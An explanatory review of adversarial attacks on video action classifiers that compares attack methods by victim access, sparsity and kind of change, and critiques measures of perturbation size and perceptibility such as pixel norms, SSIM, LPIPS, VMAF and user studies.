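# How adversarial attacks on video classifiers differ and how they are compared

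## What is an adversarial attack on a video classifier, and in what ways do such attacks differ?

A video classifier is a neural network that labels what happens in a video, usually a human action such as bowling or ironing. An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to a video so that the classifier gives the wrong label while a viewer notices little or nothing. The classifier under attack is called the victim model, and the difference between the altered video and the original is called the perturbation.

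Attacks of this kind on still images go back to 2013. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) extended them to video in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, to their knowledge for the first time. In the same year, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) explained in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* why the problem might matter in practice. Video classifiers were already used in surveillance, self-driving cars and fall detection for the elderly, and a wrong label in a care home can mean that nobody notices a fall. Many other attacks have appeared since. They share one basic method but vary it in several ways, and when two attacks differ in more than one of those ways, their success rates are hard to compare.

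### From a video file to a label

Most classifiers process a video in clips, each a fixed number of frames that the classifier receives as one input. Software first decodes the file into a tensor, an array with one number for each colour channel of each pixel in each frame. It then samples one or more clips from the tensor and resizes, crops and rescales the frames to suit the network. The network computes a score for every class on every clip, and the software combines the clip scores, for instance by averaging them, into a single label for the video. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) standardises this sequence so that attacks on different models run under the same conditions.

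Many attack papers target C3D, a network that takes clips of 16 consecutive frames, each 112 by 112 pixels in three colours. Real-time systems slide a window of this length along the incoming stream, smooth the scores over time and identify the current action from the smoothed scores. Li and colleagues point out that to hide an action from such a system, an attacker has to lower the score of the true class in successive windows.

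Victim models come from three main families:

- A frame network plus a recurrent network runs an image classifier on each frame and feeds the results, in order, to a second network that keeps a running memory of earlier frames.
- A 3D convolutional network, such as C3D or I3D, slides small filters over height, width and time together, so motion enters the computation from the first layer.
- A video transformer, such as TimeSformer or Video Swin, cuts the clip into patches and computes each patch's features from a learned weighting of other patches in the same frame and in other frames.

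Three datasets are also common. UCF101 has 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 actions, HMDB51 has roughly 7,000 clips of 51 body movements and facial actions, and Kinetics-400 has about 275,000 videos in 400 classes. Early attack papers mostly report results on UCF101 and HMDB51. Newer comparisons more often use Kinetics-400, because most current classifiers support it and therefore share one set of labels.

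### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $X$ be a clean clip of $T$ frames, each $W$ pixels wide and $H$ high with $C$ colour channels, so that $X \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times W \times H \times C}$. Let $\hat{X}$ be the altered clip, $y$ the correct class and $J$ the classifier with weights $\theta$. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, the paper that introduced an attack named DeepSAVA, write the attacker's problem as

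$$\arg\min_{\hat{X}} \; \lambda\,\ell_{similar}(\hat{X}, X) \;-\; \ell_{adv}\big(\mathbf{1}_y, J(\hat{X};\theta)\big)$$

The first term grows as the altered clip becomes more different from the original. The second measures how wrong the classifier is, usually by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. At a probability of 0.9 the cross-entropy is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Because the second term is subtracted, minimising the whole expression increases the classifier's error. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

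Mu and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ on 200 UCF101 videos, attacking I3D with a simplified DeepSAVA that always altered the first frame. They measured distortion with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score of how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 1.5 cut the average distortion of the successfully attacked videos from 0.032 to 0.020. It also lowered the attack success rate, which many papers call the fooling rate, from 51.2% to 48.2%. This rate is the share of attacked videos that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

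Other researchers fix the permitted change in advance and let the attack do as much damage as it can within that limit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, start from this version. For an ordinary classifier and a perturbation $\delta$ it reads

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \ell_{CE}\big(J(X+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)$$

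where $\ell_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest alteration an attack may make in a stated measure. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, which equals the largest change to any single value, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. In the penalty version the size of the perturbation is a result, and in the budget version it is a setting. A success rate from the former means little without the distortion that came with it.

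An attacker who knows the weights can solve either version by following the gradient. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, give the usual update for the budget version:

$$x^{t} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t-1} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss, which shows whether slightly increasing each value in the clip would help or hurt the attack. The attacker moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that helps. $\Pi_\epsilon$ then brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it. The attacker repeats these steps until the predicted label changes or the step limit is reached.

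The attack described so far is untargeted, because any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one class chosen in advance. In the penalty version, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen class $y^{*}$ and changes the minus sign to a plus, so that the optimisation moves the prediction towards $y^{*}$. On UCF101, which has 101 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 100 classes, but a targeted attack can succeed with only one.

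The gradient step also requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and Jiang and colleagues describe two alternatives. The attacker can build the perturbation on a surrogate model that they can inspect, and hope that it also works on the victim model. Or the attacker can estimate the gradient from queries, submitting a video to the victim model in each query and reading its output. White-box access is less realistic for an outsider, but Wang and colleagues defend it as a way to test defences because a model that withstands the stronger attack will typically withstand weaker ones too.

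Wei, Zhu and Su had already extended the objective in two directions that matter for video:

$$\arg\min_{E} \; \lambda\,\|M \cdot E\|_p \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\mathbf{1}_{y_i}, J(X_i + M \cdot E;\theta)\big)$$

$E$ is the perturbation. The mask $M$ is 1 on frames that the attacker may alter and 0 on the rest, so it sets the temporal sparsity, which is the share of frames left unaltered. The sum runs over $N$ videos that all receive the same $E$, so for large $N$ the solution is a universal perturbation, one pattern that fools the model on many videos. With $N = 1$ and a mask of ones, the formula reduces to an ordinary attack on a single video.

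### What time adds to the image case

The most obvious difference between a video and an image is size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the 90-frame clips that Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) fed to I3D in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* have about 13.5 million. The extra values give a white-box attacker more to adjust, but they make the attack harder for a black-box attacker who has to estimate a gradient over all of them. Jiang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that directly extending image methods to video would generally take a hundred times as many queries, and image attacks already took some 10,000 to 100,000.

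Video is also repetitive, with neighbouring frames showing nearly the same scene. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, therefore searched for perturbations on only some frames, and only in the salient regions of those frames. In 2018, Wei, Zhu and Su had already fooled a frame-plus-recurrent network on 59.7% of UCF101 test videos by altering one frame out of 40. The recurrent network carries the disturbance forward through its memory, so it also goes wrong on later frames that were not altered. However, the altered frame had to change far more strongly than any frame did when the attack was spread over all 40.

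Perturbations also differ in how much they flicker. One that would pass unnoticed in a still image can shimmer when it changes from frame to frame, and Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) object to separate noise on each frame for this reason in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*. Pony and colleagues compared two perturbations of the same juggling video, each of which changed only the overall colour of every frame. The first had an average size of 2.97% of the pixel range and an average jump between frames of 4.84%. The second was larger, at 7.45%, but smoother, with jumps of 2.20%, and they found it less noticeable. This comparison rests on one deliberately difficult video and the researchers' own impression, but it shows that a measure of size alone can rank two perturbations in the wrong order.

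Attacks on video must also deal with sampling, which is not an issue for single images. An attacker who does not control the classifier cannot know where each clip begins. Li and colleagues found that a misaligned perturbation loses much of its effect, so they trained one that works from any starting frame. Pony and colleagues did something similar, and their success rate on I3D was 83%, compared with 93% for a perturbation that had to be aligned with the video. Attacks that change only a few frames are most at risk, because the sampler may skip those frames altogether. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by putting the same pattern in every frame.

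An attack can also target the continuity between frames. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) adds a term to the objective that pushes apart the model's internal features for consecutive frames. The hypothesis is that breaking the smooth progression of these features will also disrupt models built on top of the one the attacker can inspect.

### Eight attacks side by side

Mu and colleagues compared eight attacks in their 2021 paper, which gives a useful overview of the early field. "Sparse" is the method of Wei, Zhu and Su, "Black-box" is that of Jiang and colleagues, and "Flickering" is the colour shift of Pony and colleagues. "GAN-based" is the method of Li and colleagues, who trained a generator network to produce the perturbation. "Heuristic" ranks frames by leaving each one out of the perturbation in turn. "Append" leaves the original video unchanged and puts the perturbation in added closing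 frames with a text such as "thanks for watching". "RL" comes from *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Wei and Li, 2020), which trains an agent to pick the frames by rewarding it for small perturbations and few queries. Mu and colleagues' own attack, DeepSAVA, shifts pixels and adds noise, typically in a single frame.

| | Sparse | GAN-based | Black-box | Append | Heuristic | RL | Flickering | DeepSAVA |
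|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of similarity | $l_{2,1}$ | $l_p$ | $l_\infty$ | $l_\infty$ | $l_1$ | $l_p$ | $l_p$ | SSIM |
| Spatial transformation | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Additive noise | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Identifies key frames | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Transferability study | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
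| Sparse attack | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Key frames are the frames an attack selects to alter, and transferability is how often an attack built on one model also fools another. DeepSAVA is the only attack with a yes in all five yes-or-no rows of the table, as expected when researchers choose the rows to highlight their own method.

Three entries need qualification. The $l_p$ under Flickering refers to a family of norms and leaves out that Pony and colleagues penalise changes in the perturbation between frames as well as its size. The "no" for transferability in the same column is out of date because Mu and colleagues cite an earlier preprint. The later version tests transfer. With perturbations limited to 20% of the pixel range, one built on the network R(2+1)D fooled a related network, R3D, on 74.6% of videos, compared with 90.3% for one built on R3D itself. Append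 is listed as not sparse, although only two of the 28 frames carried a perturbation in the basic experiments of Chen and colleagues.

The larger problem is that the table omits the attacker's access to the victim model and the number of queries used. RL, Heuristic and Black-box use the victim's top label and its probability, while the other five use the victim's weights. Mu and colleagues considered this distinction important enough to cite when they chose a white-box method as the main comparison for DeepSAVA. Yan and colleagues allowed 30,000 queries per untargeted attack and 60,000 per targeted one, whereas a white-box attack involves no such count.

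The table also does not separate targeted from untargeted attacks. Li and colleagues write of "targeted" activities, but they mean the true actions that they want the classifier to miss, and any wrong label counts as a success. Finally, the table does not show whether an attack uses one perturbation for all videos, and the results of Pony and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Perturbations made separately for each video fooled I3D on every video, with an average size of 1.0% of the pixel range. A single perturbation for all videos fooled it on 93% of them, with a size of 15.5% of the range. The table would list both kinds under "Flickering".

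The comparison also reflects when it was made. DeepSAVA was tested on three convolutional and recurrent models, and the journal version, *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024), mainly added a defence that trains the classifier on attacked videos. Other groups have meanwhile developed attacks that the six rows do not cover. *Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) presents an attack that uses only the victim's top label and alters a small set of pixels. Tang and colleagues attack without querying the victim, and still report success rates of 70% to 74% against C3D and I3D, on 100 videos from each of three datasets. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, use full knowledge of models that route each clip to one of several specialised subnetworks, and steer the clip towards the subnetwork least suited to it.

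### The axes of comparison

The following list adds the four missing properties to the six rows and separates properties that those rows combine. Many attacks have several variants, so an attack listed as an example of one option may also support others.

| Axis | Options, each with an example |
|---|---|
| Similarity measure | largest change to any value: Jiang and colleagues; change summed frame by frame: Wei, Zhu and Su; size plus flicker: Pony and colleagues; structural similarity: Mu and colleagues |
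| Kind of change | noise on individual pixels: Jiang and colleagues; one colour shift per frame: Pony and colleagues; displaced pixels: Mu and colleagues; added frames: Chen and colleagues |
| Share of the video altered | every frame: Li and colleagues; a few frames: Yan and colleagues; regions of a few frames: Wei, Chen and colleagues; scattered pixels: *Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* |
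| Choice of frames | set in advance: Wei, Zhu and Su; ranked by leaving each out: Wei, Chen and colleagues; picked by a trained agent: Yan and colleagues; found by trial and a statistical model of the results: Mu and colleagues |
| Access to the victim model | weights and gradients: Wang and colleagues; top label and its probability: Jiang and colleagues; top label only: *Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition*; none: Tang and colleagues |
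| Query cost | zero: Tang and colleagues; up to a stated cap: Yan and colleagues |
| Goal | any wrong class: Mu and colleagues; one chosen class: Jiang and colleagues |
| Reach across models | the model it was built on: Li and colleagues; models the attacker has not seen: *From Pretrain to Pain* |
| Reach across videos | one video: Mu and colleagues; many videos: Pony and colleagues |

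## How is the difference between the original and the altered video measured?

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in about a dozen ways. Some measures add up differences between pixel values. Others compare the two videos' local structure or the features that a neural network extracts from them, or track how the perturbation varies from frame to frame. Which of two altered videos is closer to its original often depends on the measure used.

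### Pixel norms and averages

Let $E = \hat{X} - X$ be the perturbation, $E_t$ its part in frame $t$, and $e_i$ its individual values, with $n$ values in each of $T$ frames. Three norms are common:

$$\|E\|_\infty = \max_i |e_i| \qquad\quad \|E\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2} \qquad\quad \|E\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|E_t\|_2$$

The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value in the video. The $l_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, with the values from all frames treated as one list. The $l_{2,1}$ norm is the sum of the $l_2$ norms of the change in each frame.

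Wei and colleagues chose the $l_{2,1}$ norm for their 2018 Sparse attack because minimising it tends to leave frames unchanged. Suppose one frame already carries a perturbation of norm $a$, and the attack adds a small change of norm $\epsilon$ to a clean frame. The $l_2$ norm rises from $a$ to $\sqrt{a^2+\epsilon^2}$, an increase of only about $\epsilon^2/2a$, whereas the $l_{2,1}$ norm rises by the full $\epsilon$. With the $l_{2,1}$ norm, altering another frame therefore improves the objective only if it raises the classifier's error enough to outweigh this increase. The norm has no gradient where a frame's perturbation is exactly zero, so Wei and colleagues start the optimisation from 0.0001.

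Three further measures are averages:

$$\mathrm{MAP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |e_i| \qquad\quad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_i e_i^2 \qquad\quad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAP is the mean absolute perturbation. A paper that reports it has to state whether $N$ includes the unaltered frames. MSE, the mean squared error, gives large changes more weight because it squares them. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts the MSE into decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and a tenfold fall in MSE adds 10 dB. For perturbations of the same video, MSE and PSNR add no information to the $l_2$ norm, and all three rank the perturbations in the same order.

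### Two perturbations, one video

Suppose a 40-frame video has two possible perturbations, each spread evenly over the pixels it alters. Perturbation A has an $l_2$ norm of 1 in every frame. Perturbation B has a norm of about 6.32, the square root of 40, in one frame and leaves the other 39 unchanged.

We can convert these norms into colour changes by assuming that each frame has 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, as for C3D, with values between 0 and 1. A frame then has 37,632 values, whose square root is about 194. So A changes every value by 1/194, or about 1.3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary video file. B changes the values in its single frame by 8.3 steps.

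| Measure | A: all 40 frames | B: one frame | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_2$ norm | 6.32 | 6.32 | tie |
| MSE, in squared steps | 1.73 | 1.73 | tie |
| PSNR | 45.8 dB | 45.8 dB | tie |
| $l_\infty$ norm, in steps | 1.3 | 8.3 | A |
| $l_{2,1}$ norm | 40 | 6.32 | B |
| MAP over all frames, in steps | 1.3 | 0.21 | B |

Plinskiy and colleagues set an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for white-box attacks in VCR-Bench. That budget would allow A but exclude B, whereas a ceiling of 10 on the $l_{2,1}$ norm would allow B but exclude A. Attacks that spread their changes thinly therefore score low under $l_\infty$, while those that concentrate them score low under $l_{2,1}$ or MAP, regardless of what a viewer would see. None of the six measures takes the underlying picture into account either, so a change of 8 steps counts the same on a blank wall as on gravel.

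### The case for structural similarity

SSIM takes the picture into account by comparing small windows. For a window $x$ in the original frame and the window $\hat{x}$ at the same place in the altered frame,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2m\hat{m} + C_1}{m^2+\hat{m}^2+C_1} \cdot \frac{2c + C_2}{v+\hat{v}+C_2}$$

Here $m$ and $\hat{m}$ are the mean brightness of the two windows, and $v$ and $\hat{v}$ are their variances, which reflect contrast. The covariance $c$ is high when both windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1. The software slides the window across the frame and averages the scores, then usually averages the frame scores over the video.

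The SSIM differs across the following three changes, although their $l_\infty$, $l_2$ and mean absolute sizes are the same. On a mid-grey wall with a mean of 128 and a variance of 25, random noise that moves each value up or down by 8 steps lowers the SSIM to about 0.63, using the usual constants of 6.5 and 58.5. On a busy texture with a variance of 2,500, the same noise lowers it only to 0.99, which fits the common experience that texture hides noise. Brightening the whole wall by 8 steps leaves the SSIM at 0.998 because contrast and structure don't change.

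Mu and colleagues built DeepSAVA on SSIM mainly because their attack displaces pixels as well as adding noise, and slightly rotating or rescaling a frame produces a large pixel norm even though the change looks minor. They argue that cameras shake in ordinary use, so a measure that treats such movement as a large change excludes realistic examples. SSIM also has a gradient, so an attacker can put it directly into the objective. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about rotated and shifted images, and adds that removing a few important edges can look like a large change even when the norm is small.

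This is a strong argument against using pixel norms for attacks that move pixels, but a weaker one for using SSIM. SSIM compares windows at the same position, so a shift wider than the grain of a texture reduces the covariance and therefore the score. Mu and colleagues illustrate SSIM's advantage with four distorted versions of one picture and otherwise rely on earlier work on image quality.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test. Participants strengthened a perturbation of a picture step by step until they just noticed it. If a measure matched human vision, its value at that point would be the same for every kind of perturbation. The researchers recruited 68 people, kept the 42 who passed all attention checks, and tried ten kinds of perturbation on pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat.

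No measure had a constant value at the point where participants noticed the change. When 288 altered values were scattered across the cat picture, the median participant noticed them at a strength of 62 steps. When the same number lay around the cat's eyes, 37 steps were enough. At equal strength, these two perturbations are the same size under every pixel norm, so no choice of norm can account for the gap. SSIM also failed, because its value at the point of notice on the panda picture differed significantly between a uniform change and an adversarial one. The pixel 3-norm, which hardly any attack paper uses, came closest to a constant value. However, the experiment only changed values in place, so it did not test Mu and colleagues' main example, the rotated frame.

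Sen and colleagues also examined why pixel norms are so widely used. Of 27 highly cited attack papers that used them, about half did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception.

A separate objection is that researchers should not judge an attack by the measure it optimises. In one comparison on the frame classifier Inception-v3, Mu and colleagues measured the average perturbation of two attacks, DeepSAVA and Sparse, by both the $l_{2,1}$ norm and one minus SSIM. Each attack had the smaller value on the measure it minimises, with Sparse lower on the $l_{2,1}$ norm (0.062 against 0.071) and DeepSAVA lower on one minus SSIM (0.0508 against 0.0512).

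The second margin is tiny, and it depends on how the average is computed. The formula counts every failed attack as having the maximum permitted distortion, which raises the average for whichever attack fails more often. Solving the formula for the successful videos alone gives an SSIM loss of about 0.042 for DeepSAVA and 0.011 for Sparse. DeepSAVA succeeded on 77% of the videos and Sparse on 42%, so DeepSAVA's successes probably include harder cases. Even so, the SSIM result does not show that DeepSAVA's altered videos looked better.

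A score for a whole video can also hide a large change to a single frame. Mu and colleagues sum the SSIM loss over the frames in the main text of their paper but average the score over the video in the appendix. For a 40-frame video, the two losses differ by a factor of 40. If an attack altered only one of those frames, the video's average score could still be 0.96 with that frame's SSIM at −0.6, where 0 already means no resemblance.

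### Measuring change over time

Frame-averaged SSIM, like the norms, does not depend on the order of the frames, so shuffling the original and the altered video in the same way leaves the scores unchanged. If the grey wall from the example became 8 steps brighter in one frame and 8 steps darker in the next, it would flicker, yet every frame would have an SSIM of about 0.998.

Pony and colleagues addressed this in their flickering attack, published in 2021, which adds one shift per colour to each frame. The perturbation $\delta$ therefore has only $3T$ numbers, and the objective penalises both its size and its movement:

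$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\|\delta\|_2^2 \qquad\quad D_2 = \frac{\|\delta'\|_2^2 + \|\delta''\|_2^2}{3T}$$

Here $\delta'$ is the difference between the shifts in neighbouring frames, which viewers see as flicker, and $\delta''$ is the change in that difference, which is large at a sudden spike. In their results, Pony and colleagues report two simpler quantities as percentages of the pixel range:

$$\text{thickness} = \frac{1}{3T}\|\delta\|_1 \qquad\quad \text{roughness} = \frac{1}{3T}\|\delta'\|_1$$

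Thickness is the MAP over all frames, and roughness is the average change from one frame to the next. None of the reported measures corresponds to the spike penalty.

Roughness can differ between perturbations that have the same values in the earlier table. If perturbation A puts the same pattern in all 40 frames, its roughness is zero. If the pattern instead reverses its sign in every frame, each value changes by 2.6 steps from one frame to the next, but every norm and average in the table stays the same. For B, which appears once and vanishes, the average change over the whole video is 0.4 steps.

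Researchers disagree about which of these a viewer would notice first. Pony and colleagues think a perturbation in only a few frames is easier to spot because its pattern is unnatural, whereas a shift in colour can pass for a change in the lighting. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view. They alter a single frame, which is on screen for 33 or 40 milliseconds, and cite earlier findings that people detect artefacts that change over time more easily than spatial ones. They also report a viewing test in support of their attack. The earlier findings don't settle the disagreement, because a pattern that appears for one frame is also a change over time.

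Roughness ignores motion in the scene. A fixed pattern has zero roughness even when the camera pans and the pattern slides across the objects. Measures based on optical flow, an estimate of where each pixel moves between frames, can detect this. They shift one frame along the estimated motion to line it up with another, then measure the remaining difference. *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer* (2024), a review of methods that repaint videos in an artistic style, considers this "warping error" the most reliable measure of temporal consistency. It also lists measures that need less computation, such as the mean and variance of the differences between adjacent frames.

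Tang and colleagues use a version of this for FeatureFool, their attack that needs no queries. Their Temporal Inconsistency index is

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{1}{2(T-1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\big[d(\hat{x}_t,\hat{x}_1) + d(\hat{x}_t,\hat{x}_{t-1})\big]$$

where $d$ aligns the second frame with the first and averages the absolute differences, leaving out regions where the flow is unreliable. Comparing each frame with frame 1 as well as with its predecessor also catches slow drift.

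Their comparison of two attacks on UCF101, with I3D as the victim model, shows how much SSIM can miss. Both attacks cover parts of the picture with patches. SSIM was 0.735 for Sparse-RS and 0.741 for PatchAttack, so by this measure PatchAttack's videos were marginally closer to the originals. But PatchAttack's inconsistency index was 158, compared with 5.8 for Sparse-RS.

The index also responds to patterns that do not flicker. FeatureFool adds the same pattern to every frame, so the pattern's roughness is zero before pixel values are clipped to the valid range. Yet when Tang and colleagues raised the pattern's strength from 0.1 to 1.0 against C3D on UCF101, the index rose from 2.4 to 10.0.

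The index uses only the altered video. Camera noise, cuts and errors in the flow estimate also raise it, so a reader cannot tell how much the attack added without the value for the clean video. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026), a paper on compact video codes, avoids this problem by applying the flow to the error, which is the difference between the reconstructed and the original frame. This cancels real movement and leaves only instability in the error. In an attack, the error is the perturbation, so the same calculation would work there.

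Attacks that do not limit pixel changes need other evidence that the altered video is stable. *ReToMe-VA* (2024), which alters videos with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), reports separate scores for motion smoothness, flicker, and the consistency of the subject and the background.

### Learned and fused scores

Newer measures use human judgements or networks trained to recognise images. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both frames through an image network and compares the features at several layers. Its weights are fitted to people's choices of which of two distorted pictures is closer to a reference. DISTS, or deep image structure and texture similarity, also compares network features but tolerates differences in the exact arrangement of a texture, so two patches of similar grass count as close. Both measures are distances, so a lower value means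 the frames are more similar.

Netflix's VMAF (video multi-method assessment fusion) scores video quality from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. It combines measures of lost detail, preserved visual information and motion in the original video, using a model trained on viewers' ratings of compressed video. Because it measures motion only in the original, VMAF does not directly measure flicker in the perturbation.

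There is good evidence that LPIPS reflects how noticeable changes to images are. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested how easily people noticed several types of attack, including noise, recolouring and displaced pixels, and compared the results with the average LPIPS distance of each type. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used features from AlexNet, an early image network. Even with features from an untrained network, LPIPS matched people's perception better than the $l_2$ norm did.

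Sen and colleagues had found the reverse for another feature distance. When people could just notice a change to the macaw, the median distance was 13.6 for an adversarial perturbation and 1.8 for scattered dots. They took their features from the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, the network that the adversarial perturbation was designed to fool. An attack changes the features of the network it targets, so a distance computed from those features exaggerates the change a person sees. LPIPS with a different network largely avoids this problem. However, the 0.94 correlation was measured across types of attack, so it is weaker evidence about single images.

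Similarity scores can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) took pairs of distorted images that a metric had ranked by closeness to a reference, and made a small further change to try to reverse the ranking. LPIPS with AlexNet agrees with human viewers better than SSIM does, but changing single pixels reversed 82% of its rankings, compared with 18% of SSIM's.

Scores that judge a video without its original are no safer. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) tested 15 of them and found all were susceptible to attack, though some much less than others. MSU (2023), the Moscow State University group behind that test, runs a public benchmark that now covers more than 40 metrics and nine attacks. Since September 2024, it has also included metrics that use the original. An attacker who optimises one of these scores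 can therefore get an excellent value without making the video look correspondingly better, which strengthens the objection to judging DeepSAVA by SSIM.

Even when nobody sets out to manipulate them, the scores diverge. Plinskiy and colleagues report five of them for 19 victim models in VCR-Bench, averaged over all attacks. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Victim model | MSE (lower is closer) | PSNR (higher) | SSIM (higher) | LPIPS (lower) | VMAF (higher) |
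|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 10.36 | 43.71 | 0.935 | 0.0749 | 97.4 |
| TimeSformer | 10.79 | 42.90 | 0.941 | 0.0754 | 90.9 |
| Video Swin | 11.71 | 43.85 | 0.928 | 0.0704 | 96.3 |
| MViTv2 | 6.04 | 46.33 | 0.963 | 0.0487 | 96.8 |
| ONE-PEACE | 7.08 | 45.47 | 0.954 | 0.0349 | 97.0 |
| UniFormer | 7.22 | 45.79 | 0.954 | 0.0512 | 97.5 |

The attacked videos for TimeSformer are closer to the originals than those for C2D by SSIM, but further from them by the other four scores. The SSIM gap is only 0.006 and the LPIPS values are nearly equal, so those two comparisons could easily change with another set of videos. The VMAF gap is 6.5 points, almost the entire range between the best and worst models, with C2D second of the 19 models and TimeSformer last. The model with the least visible attacks also depends on the score. It is MViTv2 by MSE, PSNR and SSIM, ONE-PEACE by LPIPS, and UniFormer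 by VMAF.

C2D and Video Swin show a different kind of disagreement. C2D has the lower average MSE, but Video Swin has the higher average PSNR, even though PSNR is only a rescaled MSE. For individual videos, a lower MSE always means a higher PSNR, but this need not hold for averages. Because PSNR is logarithmic, a few badly distorted videos can raise the average MSE a lot while lowering the average PSNR only a little. C2D's average MSE corresponds to a PSNR of 38.0 dB, nearly 6 dB below its reported average of 43.7 dB. Reporting only one of the two averages hides how unevenly the distortion is spread across videos.

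### What viewers notice

According to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, researchers sometimes ask people to judge the difference instead of using a formula, because computed scores do not always match human perception. Most of these tests use still images, and the result depends heavily on the question people are asked.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four image attacks at the same $l_\infty$ budget of 16 steps. Ten participants each saw 40 images and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, so attacks with the same $l_\infty$ budget can differ in how visible they are. These percentages are not detection rates, because all 40 images were altered. In a separate test that mixed altered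 and clean images, people identified 42% of the best attack's images as altered at 16 steps and 27% at 8 steps.

Opinions also differ on what counts as a small budget. VCR-Bench uses 8/255, a standard setting in the field. But *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people on budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and first showed them an image at 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed image.

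Small tests can make an attack look better hidden than it is, because they may collect too few answers to detect a difference. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, therefore set a tolerance in advance. Altered images count as imperceptible only if people's average rating of how modified they look is within 0.2 points of the rating for real images. They screened participants for colour blindness and attention, and collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people. All six attacks they tested, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, failed to meet this standard. These attacks have no pixel budget, so the result does not carry over to attacks that add small amounts of noise, but it weakens claims of invisibility that rest on computed scores alone.

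There is less evidence for video. *Just One Moment* has its viewing test, and *StyleFool* (2022), which restyles the colours and textures of a whole video, includes a user study that found the altered videos indistinguishable from the originals. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) uses perturbations for protection, altering a genuine video so that any later face forgery shows obvious purple marks. Forty people judged whether videos looked suspicious or fake, with 100 videos in each condition. They flagged 0.8% of the untouched videos and 3.26% of the protected ones. The second rate is low, but it is about four times the first. Participants were looking for fakes, and they might well have noticed more if they had compared each video with its original and looked for any difference.

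## What kind of change does the attack make to the video?

An attacker can keep viewers from noticing a change by making it too faint to see, like slight noise spread over the picture, or by making it look like part of the video, such as a scrolling comment, a logo or a closing title. The two approaches need different limits because noise has to stay faint, while a comment can turn black pixels white as long as viewers take it for a comment.

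### Noise on individual pixels

The most common attack adds a separate number to each colour value, usually within an $l_\infty$ budget. Even a small budget can be enough to make a classifier fail. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) attacked 3D ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network, on UCF101 with white-box noise that changed each colour value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. Five gradient steps reduced its accuracy from 89.0% to 3.3%.

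Newer models are little more robust. In 2026, Plinskiy and colleagues ran I-FGSM, another iterative gradient attack, on 100 Kinetics-400 videos with a budget of 8/255. The attack had a 93.0% success rate across the models in VCR-Bench, many of which are transformers.

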